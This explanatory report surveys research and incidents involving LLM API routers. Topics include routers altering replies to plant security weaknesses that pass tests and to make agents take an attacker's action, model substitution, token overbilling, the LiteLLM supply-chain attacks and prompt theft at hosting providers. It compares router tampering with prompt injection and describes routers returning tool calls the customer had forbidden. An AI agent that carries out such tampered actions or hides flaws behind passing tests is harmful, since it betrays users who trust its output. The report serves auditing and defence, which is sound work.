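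Only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed their public tests, compared with roughly 60% of the honest ones. These results do not support the description of the 69.0% in the paper's introduction as cases "with public tests still passing". The percentages imply that between 21% and 52% of runs both passed the tests and had a hidden flaw, the outcome most likely to fool a developer. The 69.0% rate also applies only to bugs that the researchers had selected as suitable for the edit.

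The result is clearer on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems with tests for the answers. Each model attempted 100 problems. Programs passed the public tests in 62.4% of runs with altered replies and 65.4% of runs with unaltered ones, so a developer watching the pass rate would see little difference. Nearly all the passing programs from altered replies contained the weakness, which amounts to about 62% of all runs with altered replies. None of the programs from unaltered replies contained it.

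The tests passed because they checked whether the program worked, and the edits didn't change that. Luo and colleagues call this "False-Green Verification", after the green mark that many tools show when tests pass. To catch such an edit, a developer would need a test for the specific security property it weakened.

On ASB, which covers agents that use tools for work other than programming, the rate of harm averaged 89.1% across five models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 61.9%, while the other four ranged from 94.4% to 99.4%. Refusals do not explain Claude's lower rate, because MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, refused in 54% of cases, compared with Claude's 27%, and had the highest rate of harm. The router makes its change after the model has replied, so the model's good judgement offers limited protection.

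The paper compares these results with direct prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions into the text the model reads. This attack worked on 42.6% of ASB tasks. Luo and colleagues warn that the two aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the instructions, while a router can override the model's output.

Users are likely to notice an attack that ruins their own task. Luo and colleagues tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark, with tasks in banking, office work, Slack messaging, and travel. With altered replies, the agent took the attacker's action in 72.5% of cases and completed the user's task in 50.3%. Under prompt injection, it completed the user's task in only 11.4%. In about half the cases with altered replies, then, the user would have received the requested result and seen nothing obviously wrong.

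## Do routers deliver the model and the token counts they charge for?

A router that never alters a command can still cheat its customers by running a cheaper model than they paid for or charging for tokens they never used. Three research groups have bought access from routers and compared the results with those from the providers' official APIs. All three found routers whose answers clearly differed from the official ones, and the two larger studies also found routers that matched closely. The samples are small and not random, so they cannot show how common the bad routers are.

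### Unofficial sellers behind published research

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, their term for routers that sell access to restricted models through the seller's own accounts and don't document where requests go. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing, and gateways that use the customer's own keys.

The researchers found these sellers by reading other researchers' code. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that had public code and called a language model's API, 21 sent requests to a shadow API. Searching GitHub for the same addresses eventually led to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

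Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular services between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their two best-known figures come from these endpoints and don't cover the other 14 services.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the medical licensing questions in MedQA correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three routers. The largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. Most gaps were much smaller. On mathematics and science questions, one of the three routers averaged only 2.64 points below the official APIs.

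Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed an identity check, in which a program compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Six looked like weaker models than the customer had ordered, including one sold as GPT-4o mini whose answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Four looked like newer or larger models than ordered, and one looked like a different release of the right DeepSeek model. One seller charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and apparently supplied the newer 2.5 Flash.

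The identity check and the test scores often conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst scores in the study, yet it passed the identity check at all three routers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short. The three routers' answers matched Google's on almost the same share of MedQA questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%, so the routers may have shared a supplier or a software setting.

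The opposite happened with GPT-5. At two routers, its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, but its scores on a hard mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 points. A model that small could hardly score so close to GPT-5 on this test, so either the identity match was wrong or the routers sent only some requests to the smaller model. The paper says a substitute can do as well on standard tests and worse on harder reasoning, but that doesn't explain this result, because the competition was the harder reasoning test.

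These differences affect the results of papers that relied on such sellers. In one test of whether a model would help with harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the models served by the routers scored about 0.67. A safety paper that used one of these routers would have made Gemini look safer than it was.

### Ten routers and a memory test

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, built GateScope, a set of tests that anyone with a customer account can run. They asked 24 models 55 questions through the official APIs and trained a program to recognise each model from features of its answers, such as their correctness and number of steps. They then asked the questions through ten commercial routers, whose names they disguised.

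The program recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers as GPT-5's. Of the nine routers that sold GPT-5, five scored 89% or more and three scored below 50%, the lowest at 13%.

GateScope also tests whether a router passes on all of a long conversation. The tester tells the model that it is a toy expert whose favourite toy is LEGO, changes the favourite to Transformers at the eleventh turn, and asks about both at the end of 25 turns. The official GPT-4o answered the last two questions correctly in all five runs. Through one router, it got one right once and the other twice. The official GPT-4o mini did just as badly, so the router may have supplied a cheaper model. It may also have dropped early messages to save tokens.

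For GPT-4o, eight of the ten routers charged what their published prices implied. The other two overcharged, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%. The latter billed $11.09 for a conversation that should have cost $6.81 at its published prices. The same conversation cost $2.27 at OpenAI.

The eight matching bills don't show that the token counts were right, because Lin and colleagues calculated the expected charge from the counts that the routers themselves reported. One of the eight charged exactly the expected amount, but it reported 365,097 output tokens for the test conversation. OpenAI reported 201,060, and no other router reported more than 227,000.

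### Twenty routers, tested twice

Wu and colleagues ran the most careful of the three studies in October 2026, with current models. They tested 20 routers that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. On average, ten advertised prices more than 5% below the official ones, nine were within 5%, and one was more than 5% above. The researchers looked for routers that an individual developer in the United States might find, using chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. They kept only those that had an English interface, accepted a card or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15.

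They chose 25 questions for each model that the official version usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each router every question five times and put the same questions to the official API, in most cases on the same day. Providers update their models, so a comparison with older answers from the official API could make an honest router look dishonest.

The measure is the difference between two success rates,

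RD = *h*ₒ/*n*ₒ − *h*ᵣ/*n*ᵣ,

where *h* is the number of correct answers, *n* is the number of scored answers, and the subscripts stand for the official API and the router. A positive RD means that the router did worse. The researchers flagged a router if the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, or if it was at least 20 points and came close to significance. They called a significant difference of more than 20 points "confirmed" and the others "suspected". "Confirmed" describes only the size of the difference and does not mean that they had confirmed model substitution.

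In the first round, seven of the ten cheap routers were flagged for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the usual 5% threshold. A stricter count of flags gave seven against one (p = 0.02), but the researchers added it after the main test missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

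How they recruited routers also weakens the comparison. They enlarged the sample after promising results from a pilot on four cheap routers, and all four are among the seven with flags. Without those four, three of the six remaining cheap routers have flags. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but with only three sellers they could easily have missed one. A low price is a reason to check a router, but full-price routers still need checking.

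A count of flags also doesn't show the very large differences in size. The table shows some of the results, using the study's router numbers.

| Router and model | Advertised price | Points below the official API, first round | Points below, 11 to 18 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| R20, Claude Opus 5 | Low | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| R11, Claude Opus 5 | Low | 57.4 | 28.0 |
| R10, Claude Opus 5 | Same as official | 19.2 | 20.0 |
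| R17, GPT-6 Astra | Low | 24.0 | 3.2 |
| R08, GPT-6 Astra | Low | 18.4 | 0.8 |
| R19, GPT-6 Astra | Low | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| R02, GPT-6 Astra | Same as official | −2.4 | 24.8 |

R20 answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly. R19 scored less than six points below the official API, but each router counts as one flagged router.

The second round covered 35 of the original 36 combinations of router and model. Nine were flagged in both rounds, 19 in neither, five only in the first and two only in the second. One of these seven changes disappears if both rounds use the same statistical correction. Three of the five lost flags were for differences of under nine points, which could easily be due to chance. The falls at R17 and R08 are harder to explain by chance.

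R02 charged the official price and showed no problems in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and the Super Bowl of early 2026 had not happened yet, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. This would make sense if R02 had started sending part of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tested R02 only in the first round would have missed the change.

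Wu and colleagues did not test the official APIs against themselves in the same way, so nobody knows how often a flag would appear or disappear even if the router hadn't changed. But the official APIs' success rates stayed between 95% and 100% throughout, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points or more.

### Why a lower score does not identify the model

A router can lower a model's score without replacing the model. In an early pilot, the researchers told the official Claude Opus model to refuse questions it could not answer, and it got 6 of 40 right. After they removed that instruction, it got 20 right. A router that added a similar line to every request could fail the test even if it served the genuine model.

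Some of the flagged routers show signs of this. R10's replies mentioned disabled tools, as if the router had wrapped each request in the instructions of a coding program. R12 gained a flag for Opus in the second round because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and the flag disappears if refusals don't count as wrong answers. Customers still get worse service in these cases, but they have no proof that the router substituted another model.

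A clean result also proves little. In the researchers' simulations, a router that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna was almost never flagged.

### Tool calls the customer had forbidden

An agent can set `tool_choice: none` in a request to forbid the model from calling tools. In the first round, four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls for Claude Opus 5 despite this setting, 24 of them from R11. Another router, R08, returned two calls to a web search tool when the request had offered no tools. The official APIs never did either of these things.

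The forbidden calls were harmless, since they named a dummy tool that does nothing, and the researchers did not run them. But a client that runs tool calls without checking them against its own settings would have run all of these. The calls may have come from the router, a model that ignored the setting, or a fault in converting between formats. None of the routers returned forbidden calls in the second round.

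### How a bill can be right and still too high

A token bill adds up several products:

charge = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *n* is the number of tokens of one type, such as new input, cached input or output, and each *p* is the listed price for that type. The customer can look up the prices, but the router supplies the counts, so recalculating the bill checks only the router's arithmetic, not the counts.

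Wu and colleagues therefore also checked the token counts by sending identical requests to the routers and the official APIs and comparing the input tokens each reported. Five routers reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. For one GPT-6 Astra question, the official API reported 36 tokens, while routers R01 and R20 each reported 4,416 and R11 reported 4,418.

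Six of the 20 routers let customers read their account balance automatically. At all six, the balance fell by the reported tokens times the listed prices, to the cent. Only one of the six, R11, had reported thousands of extra tokens, and its second-round bill of $1.20 included them. The study's data don't show whether the other four routers that reported extra tokens charged for them.

At R11's prices, the extra tokens made the input for one short question cost 17 times as much. The router classed 4,224 of the 4,418 tokens as cached, at $0.15 per million, and the other 194 as new input, at $1.50 per million, so the input cost about 0.092 cents. The official count of 36 tokens would have cost 0.0054 cents at R11's price for new input. A fixed surplus matters less when requests are long. For a coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens of history each time, 4,400 more would add under 5%, though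 R10's surplus of about 59,500 would add about 60%.

The extra tokens may come from a long hidden instruction that the router added to each request, in which case the count is accurate but the router changed the request. Or the router may have made up the number. A fixed block of mostly cached tokens looks more like a hidden instruction, because providers cache repeated text, but a router could report invented tokens in the same pattern.

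Hidden instructions might also explain some of the lower scores. Six routers got flags in both rounds, including all five with large token surpluses. But for Claude Opus 5, R20 reported 275 fewer input tokens than the official API on the accuracy questions, so unless it misreported the count, a long added prompt cannot be why it got most of them wrong.

Output is harder to check than input, because the customer doesn't know how long the answer should have been. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a seller can count tokens accurately and still raise the bill by making the model write more. They tried five methods on four open-weight models, including a hidden instruction to elaborate. Each method made answers more than ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by less than two points.

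They then tested 15 commercial services for this by asking questions with and without a prompt for a longer answer. If a service already pushes its model to write at length, the prompt adds little length. Seven of the 15 behaved this way. On models where the researchers knew whether this was happening, the test raised false alarms less than 2% of the time, so chance is unlikely to account for all seven. Some sellers may have added instructions because they thought longer answers were better, but Chen and colleagues still count that as inflation if the seller didn't disclose it.

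Reasoning tokens, which a model produces before its visible answer, are the hardest to check because services often charge for them without showing them. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three published methods for auditing token counts and found that all of them rely on evidence from the seller. In the most permissive case, a dishonest seller could inflate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn a correct bill of $100 into about $1,569.

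Receipts from the provider would help, but a router could still misuse them. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a router can count one genuine receipt twice in a bill and leave out another, so an auditor has to match each receipt to a single request.

### Why one study found malicious code and another found none

Wu and colleagues also looked for the attacks that Liu and colleagues had found at nine of 428 routers. Over the two rounds, they collected 3,332 replies to requests for code and installation instructions. Automatic checks flagged 91 with unfamiliar packages, suspicious web addresses or risky commands. The researchers read all 91 and judged them harmless. Some suggested installing scikit-learn, a common data analysis library, when it was optional.

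They found no cases in 3,332 replies. Assuming the replies were independent, they calculate with 95% confidence that their method would confirm an injection in at most 0.09% of such replies. They caution that the true share of malicious replies could be higher, because nobody knows how much the screening missed. The 0.09% is also not comparable with the 2.1% from Liu and colleagues, which is a share of routers. Finding no cases in 20 routers is compatible with a true share as high as 14%.

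The two groups also sampled different markets. The earlier sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues required an English interface and card or PayPal payments, which probably excluded many of those sellers.

Wu and colleagues also gave an attacker less to work with than Liu and colleagues, who had used a working agent with planted credentials. Wu and colleagues sent single, unconnected requests that contained no secrets, and they searched the replies for malicious content without running anything.

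They sent up to 185 requests per model in each round, so they would probably have triggered the router that waited for 50 requests before attacking. But they would have missed the one that attacked only unsupervised Rust or Go sessions, because their tests included no such sessions.

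## How can a router run in good faith still expose its users?

An honest router operator still depends on other people's software and hosts, and attackers got into both in 2026. They put malware into releases of the gateway program LiteLLM and copied prompts inside at least three companies that host models.

### The malicious releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software from which developers can install it. They did not change LiteLLM's published source code, so a customer who read it would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to remote machines, and environment variables. It sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but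 belonged to someone else. On a gateway, the environment variables may include the keys to every provider the organisation uses.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attack on LiteLLM began with an API token that leaked through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Early accounts of how the attackers got in were wrong or incomplete. LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. In The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026), the researcher Callum McMahon called LiteLLM's author "very likely fully compromised".

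In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give the same cause and explain how a scanner could do so much damage. LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran a compromised one. The scan ran in the same environment as every other build step, along with the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI.

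The two organisations also disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload.

People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that window. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over a period that long. So a little under half of the installs took whatever version was newest, and the rest probably asked for a particular older one.

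Many of those downloads were for other programs that use LiteLLM as a component, including agent frameworks, rather than for running a router. Users of those programs may not know it is there. Organisations that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because LiteLLM had fixed the exact version of each component in the image. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

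### Why it happened again in October

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build process and began signing its Docker images so that users could check where an image came from. According to LiteLLM, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026. A signature check would presumably have passed, because the real pipeline had signed the image. Security researchers did find one clue in the image's build records, which listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the genuine `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen.

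| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Malicious under several tags, including "latest" |
| How the attackers got in | A compromised scanner leaked a publishing token | LiteLLM never revoked a master key it had published by mistake |

LiteLLM first blamed the October attack on a recently patched vulnerability, but that also turned out to be wrong. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's later analysis. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a file in a public repository that contained the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

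On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there belonging to the owner of the whole organisation. With that token the attacker obtained similar tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM had required releases to be approved by an account locked to a particular device, but that same week it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

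The October malware ran whenever Python started on an affected system, even if no program there loaded LiteLLM. It looked for the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude, and for the gateway's database table of provider keys. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was testing whether stolen AWS credentials gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them. The security company Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", the use of AI models at a victim's expense. Stolen accounts are one possible source of the cheap access that resellers offer, though Wiz did not report any resale in this case.

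### Flaws in genuine versions

An attacker can also take over a gateway whose owner installed a clean copy. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* describes two serious flaws in LiteLLM that the security company Check Point disclosed in October 2026. The first let a user with the lowest level of access use the administrator's functions, read files on the server and run code on it. The second let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the provider keys attached to them. That server would presumably also receive the prompts and could answer them, acting as a hidden router behind the real one.

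LiteLLM points out that an attacker needs a valid key to the gateway to exploit the first flaw, CVE-2026-35029. This requirement gives some protection against strangers, but less in a company that gives a key to every employee and automated agent, since one stolen key would be enough.

LiteLLM had fixed both flaws by version 1.83.9, months before the disclosure. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026), version 1.83.14 came out on 25 April, so a gateway updated between then and October had neither flaw.

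In February, Obsidian Security reported a different set of flaws that also let someone with an ordinary account take full control. An attacker with full control gets every provider key on the machine. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the secret needed to decrypt them is on the same machine.

Attackers exploit such openings. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes decoy servers that recorded people exploiting a flaw in how LiteLLM checked access to tools. When a login token failed the check, the software returned a user record with no restrictions, so even the single letter `x` worked as a token. Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromised gateway where the attacker's code ran inside the LiteLLM process and searched its environment for provider keys, the master key and passwords.

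These accounts describe stolen credentials, and none describes an attacker changing a tool call on its way to an agent. But anyone who can run code on a gateway has the same plaintext access as its operator, so they can change tool calls too.

An operator who installs every release immediately could have received the malware in both March and October, but never updating leaves the old flaws in place. PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release, except for security fixes. Three days would have been long enough, because PyPI and LiteLLM had pulled all the malicious packages and images within three hours.

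Sometimes a software bug harms users even when there is no attacker. For six days in July 2026, two LiteLLM versions moved certain instructions to a different part of each request when they sent Claude Code's traffic through Bedrock. The replies were still correct, but the change broke prompt caching. Among customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that reused cached text fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. From outside, a bug like this could look much like the overcharging that Wu and colleagues looked for.

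An earlier LiteLLM bug could write customers' API keys into the gateway's logs, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. The bug affected installations with a custom filter that returned the whole request after checking it.

### How Dragos traced leaks behind the router

Even a flawless gateway has to pass the plaintext prompt to whichever host runs the model. From July to November 2026, a team at the industrial security company Dragos, led by chief research officer HD Moore, tested what happened to prompts after that. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing its own web links and working credentials. The credentials included AWS keys to empty accounts.

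Moore's team planted canaries, as Liu and colleagues had, but put a different one in every request. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of a report by Ars Technica, each secret went out in one request to one provider, so the team could keep a list matching each secret to the time, model, route and privacy setting of its request. When someone tried an AWS key, the researchers looked it up and knew which prompt that person had seen, because the key existed nowhere else and nobody could have guessed it.

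A match identifies the request and therefore the route, but every system on that route could read the prompt. To find which one leaked it, the researchers sent requests that were identical except for their keys to the same model through different resellers, then watched which keys people used. Suppose resellers A and B both buy from the same host. If people use only the keys sent through A, the leak is probably at A or at something else that only A's traffic passes through. If people use keys sent through both, the host is the more likely source.

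The comparison works only if the researchers know what the routes have in common, which outsiders often don't. The team therefore built a tool somewhat like traceroute, the standard program that lists the machines on an internet path. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team used nested error messages and image downloads to map about 2,000 routes. When a request fails, one company's error message may contain another's, which reveals that the first company forwarded the request to the second. If a prompt links to an image on the researchers' server, the server records the address of whatever system fetches it.

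Hundreds of the 2,000 routes included a system that the team could not identify. Some of these systems may be ordinary security filters or rented cloud machines, so the number doesn't measure how many routes were spied on. Still, a customer on one of those routes could not have identified everyone able to read the prompt.

A canary key that nobody uses reveals very little, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, and an attacker might have recognised it as bait and left it alone. A canary also can't show that a reply came back unchanged.

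The kind of canary matters too. There are few innocent reasons to log in with a stolen AWS key, but security software often opens links automatically to check whether they are dangerous. A visit to a planted link proves that something read the link, but not that it read anything else.

### What happened to the planted secrets

Three hosting companies showed signs that attackers were copying customers' requests. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. According to Dragos, none of the three knew until its researchers told them. The bait went through the same systems as real customers' prompts, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those prompts too.

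In the largest case, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tried some within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and attempted to create their own users so they could return later. The keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. The attackers also tried to activate models on Bedrock. The October LiteLLM thief had checked for access to Bedrock too, which suggests a market for stolen AI access but doesn't connect the two groups.

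Some of the requests stolen from the other two hosts carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) setting, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The setting probably could not have stopped the theft, because an intruder can copy a prompt while the host is still processing it. Moore noticed that one provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, and concluded that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the provider's infrastructure.

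Other leaks needed no break-in. One marketplace sends requests to the reseller with the lowest price, and Dragos found that resellers there could read and keep prompts by turning on logging. The sellers it traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to the researchers' test servers by hand. Dragos did not name the marketplace or connect it to OpenRouter. But an honest business that buys from such a marketplace to save money could expose its own customers' prompts.

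The third problem was that privacy settings gave no visible protection. From July through October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The lab's systems also opened links when the team sent requests to some US hosting companies that resold its models. Even a customer who chose one of these hosts for its US location would have had at least part of the prompt reach China.

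Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop". When a host promises zero data retention, the router usually has to trust what the host says about how it handles the request and whether it passes it on. Dragos saw someone open links months after the only request that contained them, and one link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

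The Chinese lab MiniMax has given an innocent explanation for similar behaviour in its own systems. It wrote in a notice of 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged the links and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests had the ZDR setting. MiniMax turned the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

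Even on that account, MiniMax kept parts of requests that customers had been told nobody would keep. A link can itself be a secret, for instance when it opens a private document for anyone who has it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised more caution than MiniMax's notice might suggest. It told users of three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

For sensitive work, Moore recommends running models on one's own machines or, failing that, buying directly from a major provider. Buying directly removes the unknown companies in between, though the provider can still leak. In Dragos's tests, large US providers also opened planted links after a request.

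### What OpenRouter did, and what it has not explained

OpenRouter responded on 22 November, three days after Dragos published. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three hosts, taken ZDR status away from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's offer of one model), and notified all potentially affected customers. Some of the 125 belonged to hosts the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. It has begun checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to third parties, and it plans to run its own canary tests.

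OpenRouter did not name the three hosts it removed. Its announcement links to notices from several providers, including one from Together AI titled "Security event: prompt leakage for requests in June and July of 2026" and one from Novita about the privacy of MiniMax requests on its service, along with a preliminary incident report from Phala. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that nothing connects the published notices to the removals. OpenRouter says that some affected providers have posted nothing. Together AI's notice also covers requests from June, before Dragos began its tests.

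OpenRouter stressed that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and the evidence fits that. If someone had been stealing keys at the router and using them, canaries sent to many unrelated hosts should have been used, provided Dragos sent enough of its prompts through OpenRouter. The reported thefts instead point to particular hosts. Canaries would not have revealed an intruder at OpenRouter who read prompts without using anything in them, but there is no sign of one.

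The reply doesn't show how well OpenRouter had been choosing hosts for its customers. OpenRouter had presented all 125 endpoints as suitable for people who wanted nothing stored, but it didn't explain in its announcement what it had checked first. Nor did it say there how many endpoints failed a test and how many it withdrew as a precaution, or how many customer requests went to the three hosts after the first breach in July.

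The missing names matter most to people OpenRouter cannot notify. A host removed from one router can still sell directly or through other routers, and those customers would not learn from OpenRouter's announcement that they should replace their keys.

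## What can a customer learn by testing a router from outside?

Anyone with an account can send a router test questions and study the replies. Researchers call this black-box testing because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. Most published tests check whether the requested model answered, which is one part of neutrality. The tester collects replies from a trusted source, usually the provider's official API, and checks whether the router's replies differ from them by more than chance would explain.

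A test from outside can falsely flag an honest router or miss a real substitution. Its power is the probability that it catches a real substitution. The five main tests need different kinds of access, and their flags mean different things.

| Test | What the tester needs | Questions sent to the router | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Sample replies from a trusted source | About 250 | The text differs in some way |
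| Rank-based uniformity test | A private copy of the model, so open-weight models only | About 100 | The replies are not typical of that model |
| Knowledge-boundary questions (KBF) | The official API | 105 to 681, depending on the model | The answers to obscure factual questions differ |
| Single-token fingerprints | A trusted source with reasoning turned off | 120 to 600 | One-word answers follow a different pattern |
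| IRIS | The official API and samples from likely substitutes | 80 in the main experiment | Too many replies look unlike the claimed model's |

### Comparing whole replies

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce many different replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two sets of replies, one from a trusted source and one from the service under test. In its experiments, the tester takes 25 short fragments of Wikipedia text and collects about ten continuations of each fragment from each source. A program then compares the replies in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, a pair with one reply from each set should match about as well as a pair from a single set. To judge whether a difference in matching is too large to be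 chance, the program can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and count how often a random split produces a difference at least as large.

With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. The trusted source can also be the same service at an earlier date. A flag then shows that something changed, but not which version was right.

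The test reacts to any difference in the text, even a trivial one. It flagged one host's copy of the open-weight model Mistral in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it in 21% of trials. Zhang and colleagues, who used this test as a second check in their study of shadow APIs, warn that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify the service.

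The Mistral example comes from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their own method needs only one reply per prompt from the router, but the tester must run a copy of the real model. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 replies with that copy and scores all 101 by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each chosen token stood. The router's reply then gets a rank *r* between 0 and 1, the share of the copy's replies that scored lower. If the router runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

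ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [ (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎ ]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank, and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *n*. The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where the *i*-th rank would fall if the ranks were evenly spaced. With four prompts, those positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02, while ranks of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.78, because the router's replies are all near the unlikely end. With 100 prompts, ω² exceeds about 0.46 by chance alone only 5% of the time.

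The prompts can be ordinary questions from real users, so the test is hard for a router to recognise. The test often detected models quantized to four bits per parameter, but it flagged the eight-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral only about 5% of the time, which is no higher than its false-alarm rate. It doesn't work for closed models such as Claude or GPT, because the customer cannot get a copy of the model.

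### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Most models give the same answers about common facts, and any one model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. For some facts in between, a model gives the same answer every time, sometimes a wrong one, that other models tend not to share. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from questions about such facts. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gave 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.

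The tester asks the official model for obscure numerical facts, asks about each one again under different settings, and keeps those with stable answers. The tester then runs the questions once more to measure how often the official model contradicts its recorded answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on three of its 224 questions (1.3%). Because that count is small, the test allows for a true rate as high as 4.4%. It flags a router only if the official model, at that rate, would produce at least as many mismatches as the router less than 5% of the time. For 224 questions, the threshold is 16 mismatches.

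Fang and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models. The test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, not counting the cost of creating the questions.

They also tested whether KBF and four rival methods raised false alarms over changes that an honest router might make, such as adding a customer-support prompt or using a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness). KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials, compared with 29 for model equality testing and six for IRIS. These results call for some caution because the researchers were comparing their own method with rivals they had adapted. A support prompt also changes the text a model writes, so model equality testing correctly detected a difference, though one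 the customer may not care about.

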